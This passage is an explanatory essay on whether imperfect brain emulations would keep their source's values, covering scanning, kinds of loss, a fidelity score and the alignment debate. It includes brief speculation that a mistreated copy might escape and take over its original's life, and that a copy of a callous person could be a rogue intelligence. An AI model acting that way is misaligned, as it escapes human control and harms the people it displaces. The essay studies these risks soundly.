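# Would an imperfect brain emulation keep the values of the person it was copied from?

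## What is a brain emulation, and in what ways can it fall short?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the parts of one particular brain and how they interact. The person or animal whose brain is scanned to build it is called the source, and the emulation should think and act much as the source would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard version of the idea, which is to record a brain's structure in detail, turn the record into software, and run it. Nobody has done this for a human, or completely for any animal, though researchers have built working models of worm and fly nervous systems.

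The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator mimics another machine by reproducing its inner workings. A simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincing new entries in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference also applies to values, because the diary records what its writer professed to care about, and the model has no other information about the writer.

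An emulation doesn't have to do exactly what the original person would do. Brains are noisy, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so two runs that start in almost the same state diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation's behavior stay within the range of what the original would have done under the same noise. For example, an emulation that orders tea one morning and coffee the next has no more changed character than a person who does the same.

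### Why AI safety writers want emulations

Developers train AI systems towards goals they cannot fully specify, and can only imperfectly check what the systems have learned. The hope is that an emulated person would already have human values. Some writers see emulation as a safer way to build machines with greater than human ability. Others have the more modest aim of copying trusted people many times and running them at high speed to do safety research and monitor other AI systems. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment with human values as one motive for the field. Schons, the project lead of *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), recalls in the report that this hope first drew them to the subject, but has grown less sure of it because AI is developing so fast.

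Brain emulation is attractive partly because it requires so little understanding. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a builder needs to know the brain's components and how each responds to its neighbours, but does not need a theory of how together they produce intelligence. Similarly, nobody would have to write down what a decent person cares about in order to copy that person's values. But a team that does not know which parts of a brain carry its owner's values cannot tell which omissions will disturb them, and early emulations would omit a great deal.

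### The parts of a brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. A neuron collects inputs along its branches, the dendrites. When their combined effect crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre, the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a tiny gap. The spike makes the axon release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and binds to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that trigger a response in it. Some synapses make that cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

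The same chemical can have opposite effects on cells with different receptors for it. Dopamine, for example, makes some neurons easier to excite and others harder. Dopamine and serotonin are also neuromodulators, chemicals that change the way many neurons respond, often for seconds or longer. Neuropeptides, such as oxytocin, are small protein-like molecules that often act slowly and outside synapses, on cells with no wired connection to the sender. A wiring map doesn't show these signals. Brains use hundreds of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have sensors to track only a small fraction in living tissue.

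Brains also change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Experience strengthens some synapses, weakens others, grows new ones, and alters how readily a neuron fires. The update rules determine how these changes happen, over minutes to years. Neuroscientists disagree about how fine-grained the important changes are. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in patterns of connection and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular detail inside cells. But they reached no consensus on how detailed a scan would have to be to read a memory from it. The survey covered only memory, and a person's temper or loyalties might rest on the same structures, or partly on others.

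### Scanning one brain, and learning the rules by which it runs

Building an emulation requires knowing how a particular brain is wired, how strong its connections are, and what its chemistry is. It also requires knowing the general rules for how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs and changes with experience. A scan provides the details specific to one person, and the general rules are needed to work out how that person's brain would behave.

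Scanning a brain in enough detail to resolve its synapses destroys it. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, at most a thousandth of the width of a hair, and ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. The scanners that hospitals use on living patients are far coarser than that. Electron microscopes are sharp enough, but they cannot image the inside of a thick block, so technicians fix the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image the slices one by one. In expansion microscopy, researchers instead embed the fixed tissue in a gel that swells and stretches it until a light microscope can resolve the synapses.

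Fixing a brain also stops its electrical activity and dissipates its chemical gradients. That loss may be tolerable. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops, and the patient wakes with long-term memory and personality largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of methods for storing brains, cites such cases as evidence that both are stored in lasting structure, while the contents of short-term memory probably are not. These cases apply only partly to emulation, because a surgical patient's own tissue restarts with every receptor still in place, while an emulation would start from whatever the microscope had recorded.

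An electron microscope produces greyscale images that show the shapes of membranes, fibres and synapses. These images give very little information about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, or how ion channels, the pores that govern a cell's electrical behaviour, are distributed. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that these features determine how strong a synapse is and how excitable a neuron is, so a modeller without this information has to guess. Tissue slices also fold, warp and go missing. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, point out that each lost slice breaks the continuity of the fibres that ran through it.

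Expansion microscopy recovers some of the chemistry, because fluorescent labels can light up chosen proteins in the swollen tissue. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a method that enlarges tissue about sixteenfold. The team used it to trace the finest axons in about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and measured molecules in the same tissue. But a label reveals only the protein it binds, so researchers have to choose which proteins to look for, and Schons suggests that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of labels. Collins and colleagues warn that expansion can also distort tissue over long distances and that the fragile gels can be damaged. They calculate that a human brain at 24-fold expansion could be more than three and a half metres long, so technicians would still have to cut it up. Both kinds of microscopy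 capture the tissue at only one moment, so neither shows how a synapse would have changed later.

After imaging, software traces each neuron through the stack of pictures. It sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or merges two into one, and people then correct these mistakes by hand. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping tools, estimated that this proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse connectome, more than 95% of the total, compared with about $300 million for imaging. Better software and colour-coded labels have since cut the expected cost sharply, and Schons now thinks a whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. A project short of money could still save by proofreading less, but this would leave more wrong connections in the map.

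Researchers have to learn the update rules from living tissue. They record neurons at work and adjust a model's parameters until its digital neurons respond as the real ones did. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best efforts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, for minutes or hours at a time, which is far too short to reveal update rules that work over months. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of single neurons to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape and chemistry, an approach that Schons calls speculative.

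### Four kinds of loss

Every emulation will lose some detail. A lossy emulation covers the whole brain but omits or approximates some of its fine structure. Suppose the builders represent each synapse by a single number for its strength and don't record receptor types. The model then can't distinguish two neurons that respond to dopamine in opposite ways, so a surge of dopamine that should excite one and quieten the other pushes both the same way.

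Brain emulation can work only if a model can leave out some detail without harm. Sandberg and Bostrom call the assumption behind this scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail below which whatever happens makes no difference to what happens above. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a program's logic without modelling the currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids do not. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, most experts placed the cut-off for brains somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that tracks chemical concentrations inside each compartment of each cell. Two thought that early emulations might have to model the arrangement of proteins. Seventeen years after the report, Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

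A partial emulation leaves out whole brain regions or whole kinds of process. Its builders might copy the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning, but leave out the hypothalamus, a small structure beneath it that helps to regulate hunger, thirst, sex and body temperature. A region's size is a poor guide to how much leaving it out would matter. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, which is a sensible rule for comparing projects. But the human hypothalamus and brainstem together hold less than a hundredth of the brain's neurons, so a model could lack both and still count as "whole brain".

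Other projects may capture a brain's fast signalling but leave out the update rules, producing a frozen emulation, which cannot learn. It might follow a conversation for some minutes using activity already circulating in its networks, but it would retain nothing from the conversation afterwards. Some biological evidence suggests that recall can survive without the machinery of learning. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs that block the making of new proteins disrupted a memory if animals received them during or soon after training, but did not affect recall if animals received them six or more days later. So a frozen emulation might start out with its source's memories and habits but be unable to learn from its own experiences.

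Gap-filling is the replacement of unmeasured detail with averages, guesses or machine-learned components. Schons describes the largest example so far, a simulation of all 86 billion human neurons that researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI cannot show individual neurons. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The scan made this a model of a particular person in one sense, but almost all the detail at the scale of cells was conjecture.

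Real projects will combine these losses. The Fudan model, for example, has both coarse synapses and invented wiring. Gap-filling is the most worrying loss for preserving values because it is hard to notice. A missing region may result in a missing ability, but a guessed region still produces activity. If the guess came from an average of many brains, that activity may look perfectly human even though it doesn't match any actual person's.

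### The ladder from parts list to person

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the degrees to which an emulation can succeed. The right-hand column below adds what each level would mean for values, which their ranking does not cover.

| Rung | Name | What it requires | Bearing on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a chosen size, with their properties and interactions | None, since nothing runs |
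| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D image of a whole brain | None yet |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, with a model counterpart for each object in the scan | None yet |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of a brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Too little behaviour to judge |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Human drives, but no particular person's values |
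| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to the source's than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills | The source's own values come into question |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a human role; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the source | Values match as far as others can see |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the source's | Whether it feels its concerns as the source did |
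| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the source | Whether these are still the same person's values |

Values first matter on rung 4. An emulation on that rung would want things, avoid things and learn from experience as humans do, but it could be cruel or kind, since both are equally typical of the species. A safety proposal that relies on trusting a chosen individual therefore needs an emulation on at least rung 5.

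Rung 5 is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it requires only that the emulation be more like the source than like anyone else. A copy of a patient and scrupulous woman could pass with her memories, skills and turns of phrase but only half her patience, so long as no other living person resembled it more. The criterion includes memories and skills but not motives. Rung 6a comes closer to testing motives, because people who know the source judge the emulation, but they see only conduct, mostly in ordinary circumstances. Sandberg and Bostrom set the three top rungs aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and they doubted that anyone could yet say how far success on rungs 4 and 5 would lead to success on the others.

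A flawed emulation also need not meet the rungs in order. A frozen emulation might hold most of its source's memories, a feature of rung 5, but fail rung 4, which requires a full capacity to learn. A gap-filled emulation could do the reverse, learning and behaving like a normal human being while barely resembling its supposed source.

### The field in late 2026

For the worm, researchers have about ten wiring maps and models that reproduce particular behaviours. For the fruit fly, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced in September a complete map of the male's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Mouse models cover only parts of the brain, such as 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, according to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. The largest volume of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about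 one cubic millimetre out of some 1.2 million. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a first mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that costs could be ten times higher, and that the dates could be off by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

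Other neuroscientists are much less hopeful. The median predictions in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human, more than seventy years after Schons's date. Only 7% to 12% of the people they invited took part, and they closed the survey in October 2024, before the newest tracing software came out. The respondents gave a median probability of about 40% that a preserved brain's structure would be enough, even in principle, for a successful emulation.

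Schons's dates are for rung 4, not for a model of a specific individual with that person's memories and personality. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. A generic human emulation might well have values, but it could not be said to have kept any one person's values.

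## What would it mean for an emulation to keep its source's values?

People use the word "values" for at least four things, and a copy could keep some of them and lose others. Take a nurse called Anna, whose brain is scanned to make an emulation. Her stated principles are what she says matters to her, such as honesty and her family. Her choices are what she does, such as handing back the extra change a shopkeeper gives her, or taking an overtime shift on the night of her son's concert. Her felt drives are the urges and aversions behind those choices, such as warmth at the sight of her son, guilt over a lie, or hunger. The fourth is what she would endorse on reflection, given time and the facts. Anna eats meat without a qualm, but might give it up after a month of reading about farms and arguing with friends.

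The four often disagree within one person. A smoker can believe in quitting, crave a cigarette and light one, all in the same minute.

An emulation of Anna might remember her son perfectly and feel nothing for him. It would know that Anna loved him, as a biographer would, and could correctly answer any question about what she would do for him. For a while it might do those things out of habit. But when looking after him became tiring, it would know that Anna would have kept going and lack the affection that would have made her do so. Another copy might still wince at a patient's pain but have lost the memories behind Anna's views on assisted dying, so it would comfort people as she did but give them different advice. A frozen emulation could never complete the month of reading, so its opinion of meat would stay what hers was on the day of the scan.

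Value fidelity is how closely an emulation's choices, motives and considered judgements match those its source would have had in the same situations. The definition includes motives because two agents can behave alike for different reasons. If Anna is honest even when alone, but her copy tells the truth only when colleagues are watching, those colleagues will see no difference between them. An emulation's stated principles are useful evidence about its choices, motives and judgements, but it can state principles it doesn't hold.

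The words "in the same situations" also matter, because an emulation may wake up as software, with no body and a lot of work to do. If it becomes resentful, that could be a copying error, or it could be how Anna would have reacted in the same position.

### How constant is the source?

Anna does not always agree with herself, so a copy shouldn't have to agree with her every time. Psychologists have measured how much people's values change by giving them the same questionnaire years apart. Most use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which groups values into four families: care for other people and nature, personal success and power, order and tradition, and openness to change. The usual statistic is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first ranking does not help predict the second.

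Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46, surveying them about every three and a half years. Scores for the four families of values correlated at 0.48 to 0.69 from one survey to the next. A little over 40% of the variation in scores came from the same person answering differently at different times. Steady trends accounted for only about 3% to 5.5% of the variation, which suggests that most of the movement was fluctuation or measurement error rather than lasting change in one direction. The average rating for order and tradition did rise, however, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale of 0 to 8. In a second, representative panel of 19,566 Germans, all four families of values kept changing up to about age 40.

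Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found somewhat steadier values among young adults in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*. They surveyed 270 people, aged 20 to 28 at the start, three times at four-year intervals. Stability averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. This gives a rough way to judge changes in a copy's values. If Anna barely cared about tradition and her copy has new opinions about it, she might have changed that way herself. If she cared deeply about honesty and her copy doesn't, ordinary change is a much less likely explanation.

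Personality traits, such as conscientiousness or emotional stability, have a longer record. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school and 50 years later. Rank-order stability was only 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. The average trait had moved by half a standard deviation, generally towards greater maturity. Depending on the trait, between 20% and 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. Much of that change probably came early. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis covering 178,503 people, found that stability increases through early life and levels off in young adulthood. A source scanned at 40 would therefore give a steadier baseline than one scanned at 16.

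Values seem to be about as stable as personality traits over short periods. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, their rank-order stability over three years was nearly as high as that of traits. There is little evidence on how stable they are over decades. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan approach. All of these studies use self-report questionnaires, so they reveal more about people's stated principles than about their choices or drives.

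How much a copy can fairly differ from Anna depends on how long it has been running. On its first day, it should be compared with Anna as she was last week. After ten years, the comparison should allow for as much change as a person ordinarily undergoes in ten years. A copy that differed from her on its first morning as much as the Americans differed from their teenage selves would have lost a great deal, even though living people change that much over time.

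### A score for value fidelity

A simple measure takes the source's own inconsistency into account:

**score = (how often the copy agrees with the source) ÷ (how often the source agrees with herself)**

Suppose Anna answers 100 yes-or-no questions about what she would do in various situations, then answers them again two weeks later. She repeats 90% of her answers, and her copy matches 81% of her answers. The copy's score is its match rate divided by hers, or 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.90. A perfect copy, just as changeable as Anna, would match her 90% of the time and score 1.

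The score can go above 1 if the copy gives Anna's usual answers more consistently than she does. If Anna is equally steady on every question, a 90% repeat rate means that she gives her usual answer about 95% of the time. (Two answers agree if both are usual or both are lapses, and 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90.) A copy that always gave her usual answer would match her about 95% of the time and score 1.05.

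Very different copies can all score 0.90. One might have exactly Anna's values but be more erratic than she is, giving her usual answer about 85% of the time and slipping at random on the rest. A second might be as steady as Anna but reverse her usual answer on about 11 of the 100 questions, scattered over money, health, friendship and work. It picks the more cautious option each time, so it is a slightly more timid Anna. A third might be indistinguishable from Anna on 89 questions and reverse her usual answer on the other 11, which are the ones about whether to hurt someone for personal gain.

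Random slips may be harmless, particularly if many copies of Anna vote on each decision, because the slips will mostly cancel out. Voting would not correct the shift towards caution, because every copy has it. That shift might be acceptable in a safety reviewer but a nuisance in a surgeon. The third copy is dangerous in any role, yet it would have scored higher on a test with more questions about holidays and fewer about harm. An assessor would therefore need a separate score for each kind of value, not just an overall score, with enough questions in each to detect a gap. The number of tests this requires is itself a problem.

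### What simulated people reveal about the score

This way of scoring copies of individuals comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans, chosen to represent the population, for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer as that person. The participants and their simulations completed the same surveys, personality questions and economic games, and the participants repeated them two weeks later.

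On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulated people chose the same answer as their originals 68.85% of the time. The originals repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, and those given a short self-description scored 0.70. Random answers would have matched 27% of the time, a score of about 0.33.

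These simulations contain nothing from anyone's brain, so they are closer to the diary-trained model of the previous section than to emulations, and their failures do not predict what an emulation would get wrong. But they are the best test of the score so far, and later work has revealed a serious weakness in it.

The weakness shows up in a public collection of answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced the collection and reported that people reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. Language models given each person's other answers came fairly close to that. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared them with their simulated "twins" on 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information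 about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The researchers also measured, for each outcome, whether people who answered higher than others had twins who did the same, and the average correlation was only about 0.20.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while capturing little that is specific to its original. They tested a baseline that gave everyone the average human answer to each question. On the Twin-2K-500 data, this baseline reached 92.6% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, while the personal simulation reached 89.0%. Most people are fairly close to average on most questions, so the average answer is a good guess for nearly anyone.

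Ahn and his colleagues subtracted the average answer from each person's answer and studied the differences. About 61% of the variation in these differences persisted when people answered again roughly four weeks later, so it reflected something lasting about them. The other 39% was noise that no copy could be expected to match. The simulations accounted for about 5% of the variation, less than a tenth of the 61% that was achievable. Most of the lasting variation came from how people answered particular questions, as when someone is strict about lying but relaxed about tax, rather than from a general habit of answering high or low.

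The same weakness would affect a test of emulations. A generic human emulation, the kind Schons expects first, could score above 0.9 as a copy of Anna without containing anything of hers. A better measure would start from what the average answer achieves:

**corrected score = (copy's match − average answer's match) ÷ (source's self-match − average answer's match)**

If the average answer matches Anna's 75% of the time, the copy in the earlier example scores (81 − 75) ÷ (90 − 75) = 0.40, compared with 0.90 before. The Twin-2K-500 simulations would score below zero.

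Richer records can help. In a revised version of their study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues gave the simulations both interviews and survey answers. These simulations agreed with the people they represented 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the people they represented 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time.

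The interview-based simulations were worse at predicting what people did in economic games played for real money, such as the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by an average of 0.28, no better than guessing the sample's average choice every time. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and the values they profess, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. A test made up only of survey questions would have missed this gap between stated principles and choices.

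### When a perfect copy is a rival

Suppose the scan is flawless and Anna's copy gets a perfect score on every version of the test. If Anna is generous, so is the copy. But if Anna would push past others to reach the last seat in a lifeboat, the copy would push past Anna. Both have the same value, a wish for their own survival. Such wishes are called indexical because, as with the word "I", what they refer to depends on who has them. The conflict arises on any theory of personal identity, since only one of them can take the seat.

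Less dramatic conflicts would be common. Anna and her copy would both want her house, her savings and her place in her son's life. A more faithful copy would make these conflicts worse, because a copy that had lost interest in the son would have no reason to compete for him.

A copy could instead want Anna to survive and prosper. That would serve her interests, but the copy would differ from her in an important way, because Anna cares specially about herself and the copy would not care specially about itself. So if the source is selfish, her copy can either share her values or serve her interests, but not both. Altruistic wishes don't create this conflict. If Anna wants fewer children to die of malaria, her copy wants the same children to live, and the two can work together without compromise.

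Safety proposals that rely on emulated people therefore need both a faithful emulation and a source whose values are good for others when someone else holds them, possibly with far more power than the source ever had.

### Weak and strong upload sufficiency

Cole Wyeth, who works on AI alignment, is more optimistic about how copies would treat their originals. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth treats emulation as proof that a more capable agent can, in principle, be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one. Wyeth divides this claim into two versions.

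*Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. On this view, if an emulation of a psychologically normal person came to control the world, it would protect the original and try to improve her life rather than let her be taken apart for raw materials. Wyeth is confident of this, provided the emulation has a comfortable environment and nobody does anything reckless, such as running it 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes mad.

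*Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, even when it is centred on the original. An emulation aligned in this way would pursue what the original wanted before the scan, with no special concern for its own welfare. Wyeth thinks the claim is approximately true of some people but not others, and says that no law of nature forces anyone to cooperate with their emulation.

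The support for both versions is mainly introspective. Wyeth would not exploit a copy, expects to feel sentimental about the original after becoming one, and half-seriously practises for this by not squashing bugs. Wyeth concedes that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life. The weak version seems plausible for a well-treated copy of a decent person, but it promises very little, since a copy that cared a little about Anna could still take her house. The claim also assumes that the emulation's affections work, because caring about someone is a felt drive. A copy that remembered Anna's life but lacked her feelings might not care about her at all.

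Fidelity alone is not enough for strong sufficiency. The source must also be unusually devoted to whoever she was before the scan, and that devotion must last. Wyeth doubts that it would. Without countermeasures, an emulation would drift away from its original and have to keep studying her just to remember what she wanted. Strong sufficiency would then probably decay into weak sufficiency, "or in some cases perhaps even worse".

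One commenter had met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that a flawless copy of someone like that would be a dangerous rogue intelligence. Wyeth replied that more than ten people should be emulated, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could band together and enforce norms as people do now. That answer depends on no single emulation getting far ahead of the others. Another commenter said that copying would allow bigger differences in power than have ever existed, and that large differences in power have historically led to abuse.

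A third objection came from a reader who was sure that their values had changed over ten years, and expected a copy running much faster to diverge quickly. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the changes they have been through. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, since the person doing the endorsing already has the new values. They could imagine centuries of drift turning them into someone their present self would find horrifying. The longitudinal studies support the reader's claim that people change, but they cannot settle whether the change was welcome, because nobody asked the sixteen-year-olds in Damian's sample whether they would approve of who they became by sixty-six.

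In the most far-reaching objection, a commenter argued that there may be correct ways of turning a person's vague feelings and intuitions into definite preferences, and that an emulation might lack the philosophical ability, or the inclination, to find them. It could then match its source perfectly and still fail to pursue what she would have wanted if she had thought it through properly. Wyeth doubts that such correct ways exist, and thinks the only way to find out exactly what someone values may be to run that person's mind. But Wyeth is unsure that one person's values would always end up the same, and guesses that the outcome depends on their surroundings. If so, Anna might give up meat after a month with one group of friends and keep eating it after a month with another, and a faithful copy could do either.

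## Which neural details carry motivation?

For Anna's copy to keep wanting what she wanted, its builders have to record whatever in her brain produces those wants. Nobody knows exactly what that is. Some people who have thought hard about emulation expect most of the brain's chemistry to be irrelevant, and they have two serious arguments.

### The case for needing little detail

The economist Robin Hanson argues in his book *Age of Em* that because processing signals is a brain's main function, evolution had reason to make that processing robust to other activity in cells, such as repairing membranes or burning sugar. He therefore expects the physical variables that carry signals to be largely isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't. As evidence, he cites artificial ears and eyes, which already restore some hearing and sight. He adds that most brain signals seem to be spikes,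 which are easy to distinguish from everything else happening in a cell. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, quotes the passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), mainly to disagree with it.

Cochlear implants show that engineers can replace the ear, but they are weak evidence that engineers could replace whatever makes a listener care about a voice. An implant replaces a sense organ at the edge of the nervous system and passes its signals to a living brain with all its chemistry in place.

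The other argument, about speed, comes from David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, a researcher who once worked on emulating the worm. He makes it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion of his plan for a crash programme to emulate humans. People react to a sight or sound in a fraction of a second. Several neurons in a row have to respond within that time, so each must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals drifting through tissue can only cross the tiny gap at a synapse. Any other signal involved must be electrical, and electrical signals need a difference in voltage, which in brain tissue exists only across membranes. He concludes that all the information processing in thought must depend on what happens at membranes and synapses, so a builder can ignore the machinery of the genes, the cell's internal scaffolding and much else.

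But davidad doesn't think that the shapes of membranes and synapses are enough. Much of a neuron's behavior depends on the receptors, ion channels and other proteins in its membrane, and there are many kinds. Most probably don't matter or are similar enough to lump together, but he would bet that at least dozens behave very differently from one another. A scan would have to measure the density of each of these across the whole surface of every neuron. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this would be a serious obstacle.

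The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that software might recognise each neuron's type by its shape and look up its properties, since the brain may have only a few hundred types. davidad doubts this would work, because learning changes the receptors at individual synapses, so experience can make two neurons of the same type differ. If a synapse's size indicated its strength, builders could use powerful X-ray scanners, which by one estimate could image a human brain in about a year. But X-rays can distinguish very few chemical labels, so the fastest kind of scan would also reveal the least about the brain's proteins.

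### Fast thoughts and slow wants

The speed argument limits what can happen during a single reaction, but slower processes can still affect the reaction by setting the conditions for it beforehand. When Anna's son calls out, she turns her head within half a second, but whether she turns with tenderness or irritation depends on how she slept, the argument they had at breakfast, and ten years of looking after him.

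Suppose the chemical state that keeps Anna angry fades with a time constant of 100 seconds, so that the fraction left after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/100). During a reaction lasting 0.3 seconds it falls by only 0.3%, so a modeller could treat it as fixed. After five minutes, only 5% of it remains. An emulation that held the state constant would respond correctly to the first question, but five minutes later it would still be as angry as when it woke.

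A defender of the speed argument could reply that even a slow process can only alter behaviour by eventually altering what happens at some membrane or synapse. A complete record of the membranes would therefore include the effects of every slow process up to the moment of the scan. This seems right, but the record only gives the emulation a correct starting point. After the scan, the membranes have to keep changing as Anna's would have, and much of what changes them happens inside cells, in the fluid between them, or elsewhere in the body.

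Another participant in the discussion raised a similar doubt about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which can adjust how synapses transmit signals and how they change during learning. davidad accepted that his argument had ruled out too much, and gave about a 30% chance that glia would be an obstacle too. But he noted that whatever glia compute probably also depends on membrane proteins, and that any brain scan would include glia anyway.

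### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into a *steering system* and a *learning system*. The steering system, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives and rewards. The learning system, chiefly the cortex and structures linked to it, learns within a lifetime, guided by the steering system's signals. A child innately likes sugar but has to learn that the biscuits are in the blue tin. On this account, Anna's love for her son has two sources. Innate circuits made closeness to a baby rewarding, and her cortex learned that this particular boy, with this face and voice, was the one to be close to.

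If Byrnes is right, builders face different problems in copying the learned and innate parts of Anna's values. The learned part is large and specific to her. Byrnes holds the conventional view that learning consists mainly of lasting changes in and around synapses, so a good scan of the cortex might capture most of it. In his 2023 essay, he imagines a well-understood emulation as readable learning algorithms loaded with enormous, unreadable tables of numbers from the scan. Those tables would hold the person's experience, beliefs and desires. The innate part is much smaller, but the hypothalamus relies heavily on chemical signals that a wiring map omits. An emulation with an excellent copy of Anna's cortex could therefore still remember her son but feel nothing for him.

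There is good evidence that the hypothalamus supplies drives. Neurons in one small part of it help to control attack in mice, and experimenters can provoke a mouse to fight by reactivating some of them. But the steering and learning systems are not as cleanly divided as their names suggest. The Scientist's *Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance* describes work on how mice learn to avoid other mice, in which a drug that activates oxytocin receptors made hypothalamic neurons more likely to fire in response to an input. This suggests that oxytocin strengthens connections there, so part of the steering system may learn as well. Some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex also have oxytocin receptors, which puzzles Byrnes, so chemicals associated with innate drives evidently act inside the learning system too.

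If experience changes the steering system, giving every emulation the same standard hypothalamus would leave out something particular to Anna's.

### Signals that a wiring map would miss

Byrnes doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without first understanding it, and he gives eight examples to explain why. Three of them are closely related to drives.

When a baby suckles, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into her blood, which makes the breast release milk. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, and it took the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others about twenty years to explain how they fire together. In a computer model from 2008, the neurons release oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs. The oxytocin spreads through the surrounding fluid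 to neighbouring cells and helps recruit them into the burst. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, which help shape the burst. A wiring map would show no connections between these neurons, so a model built from that map would have no mechanism for making them fire together.

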